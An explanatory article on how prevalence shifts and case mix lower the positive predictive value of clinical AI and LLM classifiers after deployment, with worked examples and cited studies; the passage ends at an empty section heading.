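# Why clinical AI tools lose positive predictive value after deployment

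## Clinical AI classifiers and the measures of their accuracy

A clinical AI classifier is software that sorts patients, or documents about patients, into categories. Usually there are two categories, one for cases flagged for a person to review and one for cases left alone. Older classifiers compute a risk from a fixed list of measurements such as age, heart rate and laboratory values. Hospitals now also build classifiers from large language models (LLMs), which can work directly on the free text of clinical notes. Developers normally test a classifier on a small set of past cases before putting it into use. In routine use, its flags can be wrong far more often than that test suggested.

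Stanford Health Care started piloting one such tool in early 2026. An LLM reads the notes of patients who have had colorectal surgery and lists those whose notes may meet the criteria for a surgical site infection (Tsering, *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections*, 2026). Quality reviewers then check the listed patients.

In a hypothetical example, another hospital builds a tool of the same kind. Its staff test the tool on 400 past charts, 100 of them from patients with a confirmed infection. It flags 90 of the 100 patients with infections and 15 of the other 300, so six in seven flags are correct. A few months after the hospital starts using the tool, reviewers complain that most of the flagged charts they open show no infection.

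### How an LLM classifier works

An LLM is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. To use one as a classifier, a developer writes a prompt that describes the categories, attaches the patient's record, and takes the model's continuation as the label. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which contain only instructions, from few-shot prompts, which also include worked examples. Developers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled cases, but many clinical tools rely on the prompt alone.

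*Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a working system built into the electronic health record (EHR) operates. The tool, SCM Navigator, also runs at Stanford. It identifies surgical patients whose other illnesses are serious enough that a hospital physician should manage their care jointly with the surgeon. For each operation on the next day's schedule, ordinary code fetches the anaesthetist's pre-operative note and the list of current medications. The LLM receives these documents with a fixed prompt containing the eligibility criteria. It returns one of three labels, "Affirmative", "Maybe" or "Negative", with a short explanation that cites evidence from the chart. A second call to the LLM converts this answer into a structured format, and the software writes it into the patient's record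 for a physician to review.

SCM Navigator assigns some "Negative" labels from structured fields without using a language model, for instance when the patient will go home the same day or belongs to an outside physician group. A wrong entry in one of those fields produces a wrong label, just as a misread note does. An accuracy test therefore needs to cover the whole pipeline, because testing only the language model on clean text would miss errors from the structured fields.

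Counting errors also requires reducing the three labels to two. Wang and colleagues treated both "Affirmative" and "Maybe" as flags because both were meant to make a physician look. Counting "Maybe" as a non-flag would have given different accuracy figures for the same outputs.

Other classifiers return a score that should be higher when the condition is more likely. Staff choose a threshold and flag every case that reaches it. A prompted LLM does not produce such a score by default. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares several ways to get one. The developer can prompt the model for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, or run the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often each label comes up. If the supplier's interface exposes it, the developer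 can also read the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or a piece of one) that forms its answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt built for this last method. The prompt lists three mouth conditions by number, and the model must return only the number of the most likely diagnosis, so that the whole answer is one token.

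Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) point out in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* that a model's stated confidence refers to whichever label it chose, which need not be the condition of interest. A "no" with 95% confidence corresponds to a 5% probability of the condition, but ranking patients by the raw number puts that patient near the top. Stated confidence is also coarse. When Merdjanovska and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-32B on a standard set of film-review sentences, it gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers came with exactly 95%. Cases with the same score cross a threshold together, so a hospital that wants slightly fewer flags may be unable to get them by adjusting the threshold.

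### The development set

A tool's development set is the past cases on which developers build, tune or first test it. Each case needs a known answer, and the judgment or test that supplies it is called the reference standard. For SCM Navigator, Wang and colleagues used 232 operations from December 2024 to April 2025 in three surgical specialties. Two attending physicians and a medical student reviewed the charts together, gave each case one of the three labels, and discussed disagreements until they agreed. The team then tried five OpenAI models in the same workflow and revised the prompt, aiming for 90% agreement with these labels, before freezing the prompt for live use.

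Other Stanford tools go through a similar process. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that for each new automation, the hospital assembles a dataset of patient identifiers, the relevant part of each record, the prompt, and clinicians' final labels. Staff rerun the tool on this dataset whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying model.

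These sets are small because labelling by hand is slow, so a random sample may contain few true cases of a rare condition. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page mentions a tool that screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 patients eligible for inpatient hospice care. If the screen misses few of them, about 2% to 7% of the patients qualify. At 2%, a random sample of 400 charts would contain about eight eligible patients, too few to learn much about how well a tool finds them. Developers can solve this by looking for known cases and adding them, which produces an enriched set, where true cases are more common than in routine use. The imaginary hospital did this when it chose its charts so that a quarter had infections.

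### The two-by-two table

All the usual measures of accuracy, with one partial exception, come from a single table that sets the tool's output against the reference standard. For the imaginary hospital's 400 charts it looks like this:

| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) | 105 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 (false negatives) | 285 (true negatives) | 295 |
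| **Total** | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Each measure divides one part of the table by another.

| Measure | Question it answers | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | How common is infection among these patients? | 100 / 400 | 25% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | What share of the infected patients does the tool flag? | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Specificity | What share of the uninfected patients does it leave unflagged? | 285 / 300 | 95% |
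| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | What share of the flagged patients are infected? | 90 / 105 | 86% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | What share of the unflagged patients are uninfected? | 285 / 295 | 97% |
| Accuracy | What share of all patients does the tool classify correctly? | 375 / 400 | 94% |

The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, here 15 out of 300, or 5%. People easily confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus the PPV, here 15 out of 105, or 14%. Both have the same 15 patients in the numerator, but the denominator is all uninfected patients for the false positive rate and all flagged patients for the share of wrong flags. The two figures can differ greatly when uninfected patients vastly outnumber infected ones.

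Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, from patients whose true state is already known, which suits a developer comparing two tools. Altman and Bland noted in *Diagnostic tests 1* (1994) that in practice only the test result is known, so clinicians need to know how well it predicts the abnormality, which is calculated along a row. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability of a positive test given the disease and PPV as the probability of the disease given a positive test, and notes that clinicians want the latter.

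PPV also affects the infection reviewers' workload. Dividing one by the PPV gives the average number of flagged charts they must open to find one infection. That number is about 1.2 at a PPV of 86% and four at 25%, when three of the four charts show no infection. Sensitivity could be 90% in both cases, but the reviewers could not tell, because they never open the charts that the tool left unflagged.

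Accuracy is the least informative measure in the table when a condition is rare. At the hospice screen's lower figure of 10 eligible patients in 600, a tool that never flagged anybody would classify 590 patients correctly, for an accuracy of 98%, but would miss every eligible patient.

The partial exception is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, so it needs the underlying scores; a single two-by-two table supplies only one point on it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain the AUROC more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate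 the two groups at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

A tool that only flags or does not flag can still have an AUROC if a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0. The imaginary hospital's charts form 100 × 300 = 30,000 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. In 25,650 of them (90 × 285), only the infected patient has a flag. In another 4,200, both patients have the same output, and by convention each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (25,650 + 2,100) / 30,000 = 0.925, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

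The AUROC compares one patient with the condition against one without, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. A model can therefore have a good AUROC and a poor PPV. Van Calster and colleagues say that there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful. The AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. They give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would appear to need no advanced surgery.

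### What can change a PPV

Every flag is either a true case or a non-case flagged by mistake. Prevalence and sensitivity determine how many true cases are flagged, and prevalence and specificity determine how many non-cases are, so PPV depends only on these three quantities. This holds for an LLM as much as for a blood test. Any change that lowers the true PPV, such as a new note template or a different group of patients, does so by changing prevalence, sensitivity or specificity. A PPV collapse is a large fall in PPV between the development set and deployment (the use of the tool on the ordinary flow of patients).

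A hospital's measured PPV can also change when the standard for judging flags changes. Suppose a stricter reviewer rechecks the imaginary hospital's 105 flags and rejects 20 borderline infections that the original reviewers had accepted. The measured PPV drops from 86% to 67%, even though the tool has produced the same output for the same patients. Such changes are easy to make without noticing. At Stanford, Wang and colleagues used the consensus of three chart reviewers as the reference standard during development, but used the treating physicians' own yes-or-no decisions once the tool was live. The measured PPV can also be misleading if reviewers check only some of the flags, because it may not hold for the rest.

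The figure from the development set may itself be too high. If developers try many prompts and keep the one that does best on their 400 charts, they are selecting partly for luck, so sensitivity and specificity will tend to be lower on new patients than on those charts.

### Types of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data on which developers tested a tool and the data the tool receives in use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts these shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. X is the input, here the patient's record, and Y is the outcome, here whether the patient is infected.

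In a **prevalence shift**, also called label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes. The records of patients with the condition look the same as before, as do the records of patients without it, so the distribution of records given the outcome, P(X | Y), does not change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the seasonal rise and fall of influenza as an example. Because the tool works from the record alone, it still flags the same share of infected patients and the same share of uninfected patients. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same, and any change in PPV comes from prevalence.

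**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(X), while P(Y | X) stays the same, so a given record still has the same chance of the condition. In an example from Guan and colleagues, developers trained a model on elderly patients and a hospital then used it on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic in both groups. The effect on PPV is harder to predict because prevalence, sensitivity and specificity can all change at once. PPV equals the average chance of the condition across the flagged records. If more of the younger patients' flagged records are borderline, that average falls, even though the chance for any given record is the same.

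In **concept shift**, the relation between record and outcome, P(Y | X), changes. A revised clinical guideline can cause this by changing which findings count as a case. In the pure form of this shift, the records stay the same, so the tool flags the same proportion of them. A hospital that tracked only the number of flags per week would therefore not notice a fall in PPV.

These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. When influenza is common, a note that describes fever and cough is more likely to belong to a patient with influenza than the same note would be in July, so a prevalence shift normally changes P(Y | X) too. Dolin and colleagues list changes in outcome prevalence among the causes of concept shift, which they call concept drift. Different kinds of shift also tend to occur together. Stanford plans to extend its infection pilot from colorectal surgery to hysterectomy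 and 26 other procedures, according to Tsering. The notes for those operations will read differently, the infection rates will probably differ, and the signs that distinguish an infection from normal healing may differ as well. The prevalence, sensitivity and specificity found on colorectal patients may therefore not carry over.

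## How prevalence determines positive predictive value

On its 400 past charts, the imaginary hospital's tool had a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and a PPV of 86%. A quarter of those charts came from patients with infections, because the staff had looked for them. In routine use, nobody selects the charts. Suppose that 2% of the surgical patients the tool screens have an infection, and that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 have an infection, and the tool flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 patients without an infection, which is 490. The reviewers open 670 charts to find 180 infections, so the PPV is now 27%.

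A pure prevalence shift like this is the simplest cause of a sharp drop in PPV, and a hospital can calculate its effect before launch.

### The formula

The same steps work for any tool. N is the number of patients, prev is the prevalence, sens is the sensitivity and spec is the specificity.

- N × prev patients have the condition. The tool flags a share of them equal to sens, so there are N × prev × sens true positives.
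- N × (1 − prev) patients do not have it. The tool flags a share of them equal to 1 − spec, so there are N × (1 − prev) × (1 − spec) false positives.

PPV is the true positives divided by all the flags. N appears in every term and cancels, which leaves:

PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

For the hospital at 2% prevalence, this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 0.27.

The formula is Bayes' theorem applied to a test. Getting from sensitivity to PPV requires the prevalence.

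The prevalence in the formula is that of whatever group the PPV describes, and in an enriched set the developers chose it. If the hospital's staff had tested the same tool on 100 infected and 100 uninfected charts, they would have measured a PPV of about 95%. With 100 infected and 900 uninfected charts, they would have measured 67%. A PPV from an enriched set therefore depends partly on how many non-cases somebody decided to include. Sensitivity and specificity escape this problem because each comes from within one group, as long as the charts in each group are typical of that group. (In practice both can also change between populations, because the kinds of cases and non-cases change.)

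### One tool at five prevalences

The table shows the hospital's tool applied to 10,000 patients at different prevalences, with sensitivity fixed at 90% and specificity at 95%. The 25% row matches the prevalence in the development set.

| Prevalence | Infected patients | True positives | False positives | Charts opened per infection found | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 1.1 | 95% | 92.5% |
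| 25% | 2,500 | 2,250 | 375 | 1.2 | 86% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 1.5 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 490 | 3.7 | 27% | 94.9% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 498 | 12.1 | 8% | 95.0% |

Between the top row and the bottom row, true positives fall by a factor of 100, while false positives only double. The tool flags about as many uninfected patients per 10,000 at 0.5% prevalence as at 10%, but far fewer infected ones. Reviewers who complain that the tool has started flagging too many healthy patients are therefore slightly wrong about why its positive predictive value fell.

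PPV also falls unevenly as prevalence drops. Halving the prevalence from 50% to 25% lowers PPV by nine percentage points, which reviewers might hardly notice. Halving it from 2% to 1% lowers PPV from 27% to 15%, so reviewers must open nearly twice as many charts to find each infection. Developers who test their tool on a dataset in which half the patients have the condition, and then on one in which a third do, will see a fairly steady PPV, but it will not stay as steady when the condition is rare.

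As prevalence falls, this tool's positive predictive value falls but its accuracy rises. Accuracy equals sens × prev + spec × (1 − prev), a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity. As infections become rarer, specificity gets more of the weight, and because it is the higher of the two for this tool, accuracy rises from 92.5% at 50% prevalence to 94.9% at 2%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would record a small improvement, even though most of the tool's flags would be wrong at 2% prevalence.

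Negative predictive value also improves, from 90% at 50% prevalence to 99.8% at 2%. But at 2% prevalence, a patient chosen at random is already 98% likely to be uninfected, so a negative result raises that probability by only 1.8 percentage points.

### Early statements of the problem

Psychologists identified this problem long before hospitals used AI tools. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test clinicians use to classify patients is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Nobody could check this for most published tests because, they wrote, base rates were "virtually never reported". According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993), Meehl and Rosen had also noticed colleagues mistaking a sign's sensitivity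 for its predictive accuracy.

The imaginary hospital's tool fails their test at 2% prevalence because it is right about 94.9% of patients, while the hospital would be right about 98% if it assumed that nobody had an infection. Compared with flagging nobody, the tool's 180 true positives each add a correct decision, and its 490 false positives each remove one. For any condition that fewer than half of patients have, beating the base rate therefore means having more true positives than false positives, which is the same as a PPV above 50%.

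That standard is too strict for infection surveillance because it gives a missed infection the same weight as an unnecessary chart review, which few hospitals would do. A tool that reduces the charts staff must review from 10,000 to 670 and still flags 180 of the 200 infections may be well worth having.

In 1966 Vecchio wrote about the same subject for medical tests in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The title of his article, *Predictive Value of a Single Diagnostic Test in Unselected Populations*, describes the situation that causes the problem, in which a test studied in selected patients is then used on everyone else.

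In *Diagnostic tests 2*, Altman and Bland (1994) gave a worked example using liver scans. In the study they drew on, 231 of the 263 patients with an abnormal scan had abnormal pathology, for a PPV of 88%. Three-quarters of all the patients in that study had abnormal pathology. Altman and Bland calculated that the same scan would have a PPV of 45% in a clinic where only a quarter did. Because the scan's specificity was only 63%, its PPV at that prevalence is much lower than the 86% of the imaginary hospital's tool.

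### The odds form

The formula is easier to use in one's head when written in odds, which means dividing the true positives by the false positives instead of by all flags. Odds are the number of cases for each non-case. A prevalence of 2% means 2 infected patients for every 98 uninfected ones, or odds of 1 to 49.

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [prev / (1 − prev)] × [sens / (1 − spec)]

The left side is the odds that a flag is correct. The first bracket on the right is the odds of infection before anyone runs the tool. The second is the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the tool flags an infected patient than an uninfected one. For the hospital's tool, this ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18.

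On the development set, the odds of infection were 1 to 3. Multiplying by 18 gives 6 to 1, so six flags in seven are correct. In routine use, the odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 49, so 18 flags in 67 are correct, which is the same 27% as before. The odds of infection are about 16 times lower in routine use than in the development set, so the odds that a flag is correct are also about 16 times lower.

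The odds form also gives the prevalence below which most flags are wrong. With a likelihood ratio of 18, true and false positives are equal in number when one patient is infected for every 18 who are not, a prevalence of 5.3%. Below that, the reviewers will find no infection in most of the flagged charts they open.

In *Diagnostic tests 4* (2004), Deeks and Altman illustrate the calculation with a study of smoking history as a sign of obstructive airway disease. Among patients with the disease, 28.4% had smoked for at least 40 pack-years (packs per day multiplied by years of smoking), compared with 1.4% of patients without it, so the likelihood ratio is about 20. If a patient's other features suggest a 10% chance of the disease, learning that they have such a history raises the estimate to 69%.

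Deeks and Altman also cite a common rule that a likelihood ratio above 10 is strong evidence for a diagnosis in most circumstances. The hospital's tool has a ratio of 18, yet nearly three in four of its flags are wrong at 2% prevalence. A flag multiplies the odds of infection by 18, but those odds start at 1 to 49, so they rise only to 18 to 49. The same heavy smoking history would raise a patient's chance of airway disease from 2% to only about 29%.

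### The specificity that a rare condition requires

A hospital can run the calculation backwards: choose the lowest PPV that its reviewers will tolerate, and find the specificity that delivers it. For a PPV of 50%, false positives must equal true positives. At 2% prevalence the tool finds 180 infections per 10,000 patients, so it can afford 180 false positives among the 9,800 uninfected ones. That is a false positive rate of 1.84%, and a specificity of about 98.2%. The general form is:

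1 − spec = sens × [prev / (1 − prev)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV]

Getting back to the development set's 86% would take a specificity of about 99.7%, or 30 false positives among 9,800 uninfected patients.

Raising specificity from 95% to 98.2% eliminates almost two-thirds of the false positives. Better sensitivity hardly improves PPV. If the tool found every infection and its specificity stayed at 95%, there would be 200 true positives and 490 false positives, for a PPV of 29% instead of 27%. For rare conditions, nearly all the possible improvement in PPV comes from higher specificity.

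A small development set also measures specificity too roughly to determine PPV. Among the hospital's 300 uninfected charts, five false positives would imply a PPV of 52% at 2% prevalence, and six would imply 48%. A specificity of 99.7% corresponds to one false positive in the whole set, so a single unusual chart could determine whether a tool seems excellent or mediocre.

### LLMs on balanced and realistic sets

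Few studies run the same LLM with the same prompt on both an enriched set and the full flow of cases. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu et al., 2025) reports one that did, using research papers instead of patients. It tested LLMs on a step in writing a systematic review. A database search returns thousands of papers, and researchers read each title and abstract to decide which might meet the review's criteria. As in chart review, only a small share of the documents are relevant.

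The team repeated the original searches for all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews in medicine, which produced 119,695 records with abstracts. The papers included in the final reviews served as the reference standard. The team then built what they called a balanced development set of 800 records, using every included paper and 23 randomly chosen excluded ones from each review. The 271 included papers made up 34% of the development set and 0.23% of the full set.

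The researchers tried several prompts on the 800 records, then ran the chosen prompt for each model on the full set. All five models in the table are 2024 versions. Each cell gives the development set result, followed by the full set result.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.393 → 0.419 | 0.458 → 0.004 |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 0.871 → 0.841 | 0.675 → 0.776 | 0.578 → 0.008 |
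| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.911 → 0.904 | 0.896 → 0.949 | 0.818 → 0.038 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 0.760 → 0.756 | 0.943 → 0.976 | 0.873 → 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) | 0.819 → 0.823 | 0.966 → 0.982 | 0.925 → 0.096 |

Sensitivity barely changed and specificity improved for every model, but PPV fell sharply. Even Claude Sonnet 3.5, which had the highest PPV of the five models on the full set, went from more than nine correct flags in ten to fewer than one in ten.

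Applying the formula to the development-set sensitivity and specificity and the full set's prevalence predicts the collapse in PPV but overstates it. The predicted PPV is about 2% for GPT-4o and about 5% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, while the actual figures were 3.8% and 9.6%. The actual figures were higher because specificity rose in the full set, probably as a result of how the team sampled. Every review contributed 23 excluded papers to the development set, regardless of the review's size, but four reviews with very large searches supply over half the records in the full set. Large searches tend to return more papers that are obviously off the subject and therefore easy to reject. The two sets thus differed in more than prevalence, and in this case the other difference happened to raise PPV.

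Low prevalence reduces human screeners' PPV too. Three researchers who screened the same 800 records had PPVs of about 90%. Sanghera and colleagues calculated from the published reviews that the original Cochrane authors, working through their full search results, had a PPV of 23.5%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Cochrane authors passed an abstract whenever the full paper seemed worth reading, and the reference standard counts that as an error if they later excluded the paper. The models are scored the same way although they saw only abstracts, so some of their false positives were reasonable decisions at that stage. Even so, 23.5% is a more sensible target for an abstract screener than 100%.

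A PPV of 9.6% can still save a great deal of work. Claude Sonnet 3.5 flagged roughly 2,300 of the 119,695 records, including about 223 of the 271 eligible papers. The more serious question is whether a reviewer can accept missing the other 48. Requiring two models to agree raised the PPV to 14.5% at best, but also increased the number of eligible papers missed.

In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 proofread radiologists' reports of head CT scans. For the first experiment, they took 300 real reports and made a second version of each with errors inserted. They used 200 of these 600 documents to refine their approach and tested it on the other 400. AuntMinnie's trade-press account, *GPT-4 could prove useful proofreading CT reports*, describes the first 200 as half altered and half unaltered, which leaves the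 same split in the test set. GPT-4 found 84% of the interpretive errors, such as omitted findings, and 89% of the factual errors, such as wrong measurements. Human readers found between 33% and 69% of the factual errors and took at least five times as long.

Kim and colleagues then gave GPT-4 10,000 unaltered reports that physicians had considered free of errors. It found 96 real errors with a PPV of 0.05, which implies about 1,900 flags, of which about 1,800 were false alarms.

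About half the test reports contained errors, compared with perhaps 1% of ordinary reports, and this difference accounts for much of the drop in positive predictive value. Its exact share is unclear because the kinds of errors also differed. Researchers had invented the errors in the test reports, while those in the ordinary reports were real mistakes that a physician had missed. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers explained the false positives by saying that GPT-4 could check facts but was poor at judging which of several findings mattered most, and that reports listing more conclusions led to more false positives.

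The 5% figure also depends on a strict definition of a useful flag. The researchers judged 14% of the false positives to be potentially beneficial. Counting those as useful would raise the share of useful flags to about 18%, so a radiologist would still read five or six flags for each useful one.

Newer models than these very likely make fewer false positives, but in the abstract-screening task, a model with Claude Sonnet 3.5's sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.8% for half its flags to be correct. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 1.8% to 0.19%, roughly a tenfold reduction. Halving the false positives would be a real advance, but PPV on the full set would still be below 20%.

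### Why a high AUROC can hide a low PPV

Published evaluations often lead with the AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence. The AUROC averages sensitivity over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, giving each equal weight, but few of those rates are practical when a condition is rare. At 2% prevalence, a false positive rate of 20% means 1,960 false flags per 10,000 patients, with at most 200 infections to find, so PPV cannot exceed 9.3%. Higher false positive rates lower that ceiling further. Much of a tool's AUROC can therefore come from the four-fifths of the curve's width where more than 90% of flags are wrong and no hospital would run the tool.

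Sanghera and colleagues chose prompts for abstract screening mainly by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals the AUROC for a tool with only two outputs. On the full set, GPT-4o had higher balanced accuracy than Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.926 against 0.903) but less than half the PPV (3.8% against 9.6%). It found about 22 more eligible papers and produced about 4,000 more false positives. Its balanced accuracy was still higher because its sensitivity was eight points higher and its specificity only three points lower, and the measure weights the two equally, even though sensitivity here was calculated from 271 papers and specificity from more than 119,000.

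Sepsis Watch is a neural network developed at Duke University that uses vital signs, laboratory results and other records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, which most readers would consider excellent at every site, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) ranged from 0.177 to 0.252.

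The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold, so the area under it (AUPRC) is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. AUPRC depends directly on prevalence. A tool that scored patients at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its AUPRC would roughly equal the prevalence.

The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (2024), gives the results for each department. The last column is the PPV at the threshold where the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

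| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | PPV at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 3.83% | 0.919 | 0.252 | 23.9% |
| Barberton | 3.70% | 0.906 | 0.248 | 23.1% |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 1.92% | 0.928 | 0.216 | 20.1% |
| Green (standalone) | 1.05% | 0.960 | 0.177 | 16.3% |

The model has its best AUROC and its worst PPV at the department in Green. Its AUPRC there is about 17 times the sepsis rate, compared with less than seven times at Akron City Hospital, so it separates septic patients from the rest better in Green. Patients at a standalone department are probably less ill on the whole, which would make a septic one stand out. Anyone choosing where to install the model by AUROC would put Green first, but a nurse there gets more false alarms for each real case because so few patients have sepsis.

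The alert threshold affects PPV as much as the site does. At Akron City Hospital, the lowest threshold in the preprint caught nearly 99% of sepsis cases but would have produced 147 alerts a day, with a PPV of 2.1%. A higher threshold caught 84% of cases and would have produced 29 alerts a day, with a PPV of 19.5%. The AUROC was 0.919 in both cases because it is calculated across all thresholds, although a hospital can use only one at a time.

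The organisers of RARE25, a 2025 competition for image-recognition software, designed their scoring around this problem. The software must pick out the rare endoscopy images that contain early cancerous or precancerous growth, known as neoplasia (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*). The images come from patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, who have regular endoscopies because a few of them develop cancer.

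The organisers ranked the teams by PPV at 90% recall. They set each system's threshold so that it flagged 90% of the images with neoplasia, then measured what share of all its flags were correct. Fixing recall first makes sense when a missed early cancer is the worst outcome, and it prevents a team from getting a high PPV by flagging only the most obvious tumours.

The hidden test set held 23,176 normal Barrett's images and 3,232 with neoplasia, so about 12% were positive, far more than in real surveillance. The organisers therefore kept all the normal images and repeatedly drew small random samples of the positive ones, to give 100 normal images for each image with neoplasia. The original and resampled test sets draw on the same images and use the same software, so prevalence is almost the only difference between them.

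The winning system, from the German Cancer Research Center, had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set. Its PPV at 90% recall was 32% on that set and 3.5% at the 100-to-1 ratio. The odds formula predicts nearly the same drop. A PPV of 32% at the full set's prevalence implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, which gives a PPV of 3.3% at odds of 1 to 100. That likelihood ratio also implies that the system flagged about a quarter of normal images to catch 90% of the neoplasia, a false positive rate that the AUROC does not show.

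None of the 11 finalist teams reached a PPV of 4% under these conditions. The AUPRC also depends on prevalence, but it would have made the results look better. The highest AUPRC at the same 100-to-1 ratio was 0.532, from a University of Tokyo team. The AUPRC averages PPV across all levels of sensitivity, so easy cases can make it look respectable. Jaspers and colleagues found that every system caught the advanced growths in their example images, while most missed the subtlest ones. PPV stays high while the threshold admits only obvious growths, but it falls sharply once the threshold is low enough to catch the faint early ones that the endoscopy is meant to find.

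## How case mix changes sensitivity and specificity

To calculate PPV, developers usually take sensitivity and specificity from the development set, a practice that standard teaching encourages. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls the two figures "inherently stable measures of test performance" and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts.

Changes in a clinical AI tool's sensitivity and specificity can affect its positive predictive value as much as changes in prevalence do. Sensitivity is an average over obvious and subtle cases, and specificity is an average over patients who plainly lack the condition and patients who seem to have it but don't. Both therefore depend on case mix, meaning the kinds of cases and non-cases in a population, including how severe or ambiguous they are. If the case mix changes, sensitivity and specificity change too, even when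 the tool handles each kind of patient as before.

### A worked example with look-alikes

The imaginary hospital's tool wrongly flagged 15 of the 300 uninfected patients in its development set. Suppose 63 of those 300 were look-alikes, such as patients with a red wound that was healing normally or a fever from a urinary infection. Their notes share a lot of vocabulary with the notes of infected patients. The tool flagged 13 of the 63 look-alikes and only 2 of the other 237 patients. Its specificity was therefore 95% overall, but about 80% on look-alikes and 99% on clear non-cases.

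If L is the share of uninfected patients who are look-alikes, then:

overall specificity = 0.99 × (1 − L) + 0.80 × L

The table applies this to 10,000 patients, with prevalence fixed at 2% and sensitivity at 90%, so the tool finds 180 infections in every row. The middle row has the same share of look-alikes as the development set.

| Look-alikes among uninfected patients | Overall specificity | False positives from look-alikes | False positives from clear non-cases | PPV | Charts opened per infection found |
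|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 98 | 93 | 49% | 2.1 |
| 21% | 95% | 412 | 77 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 40% | 91% | 784 | 59 | 18% | 5.7 |

When the share of look-alikes rises from 5% to 40%, specificity falls from 98% to 91%. That drop more than quadruples the number of false positives and lowers PPV from 49% to 18%, even though infections are equally common in every row.

Look-alikes can also limit how much PPV improves when prevalence rises. Suppose the hospital, starting from the middle row, runs the tool only on patients who received antibiotics after surgery. Assume for simplicity that this keeps all 200 infected patients and all 2,058 look-alikes, and removes every clear non-case. Prevalence rises from 2% to 8.9%. If specificity stayed at 95%, the formula would give a PPV of 64%. The actual PPV is 30%, because every remaining uninfected patient is a look-alike and the tool's specificity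 on look-alikes is 80%. The filter removed 7,742 patients, but only 77 of them were false positives.

A change in the mix of infected patients can lower sensitivity substantially with little effect on PPV. Suppose the tool detects 98% of obvious infections and 60% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity of 90% on the development set would then mean that about 21 of the 100 infected patients had subtle infections. If half of the infections in routine use are subtle, sensitivity falls to 79%, and the tool misses 42 infections per 10,000 patients instead of 20. PPV drops only slightly, from 27% to 24%, so a hospital that tracks PPV alone could overlook the doubling of missed infections.

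### Why sensitivity and specificity move together

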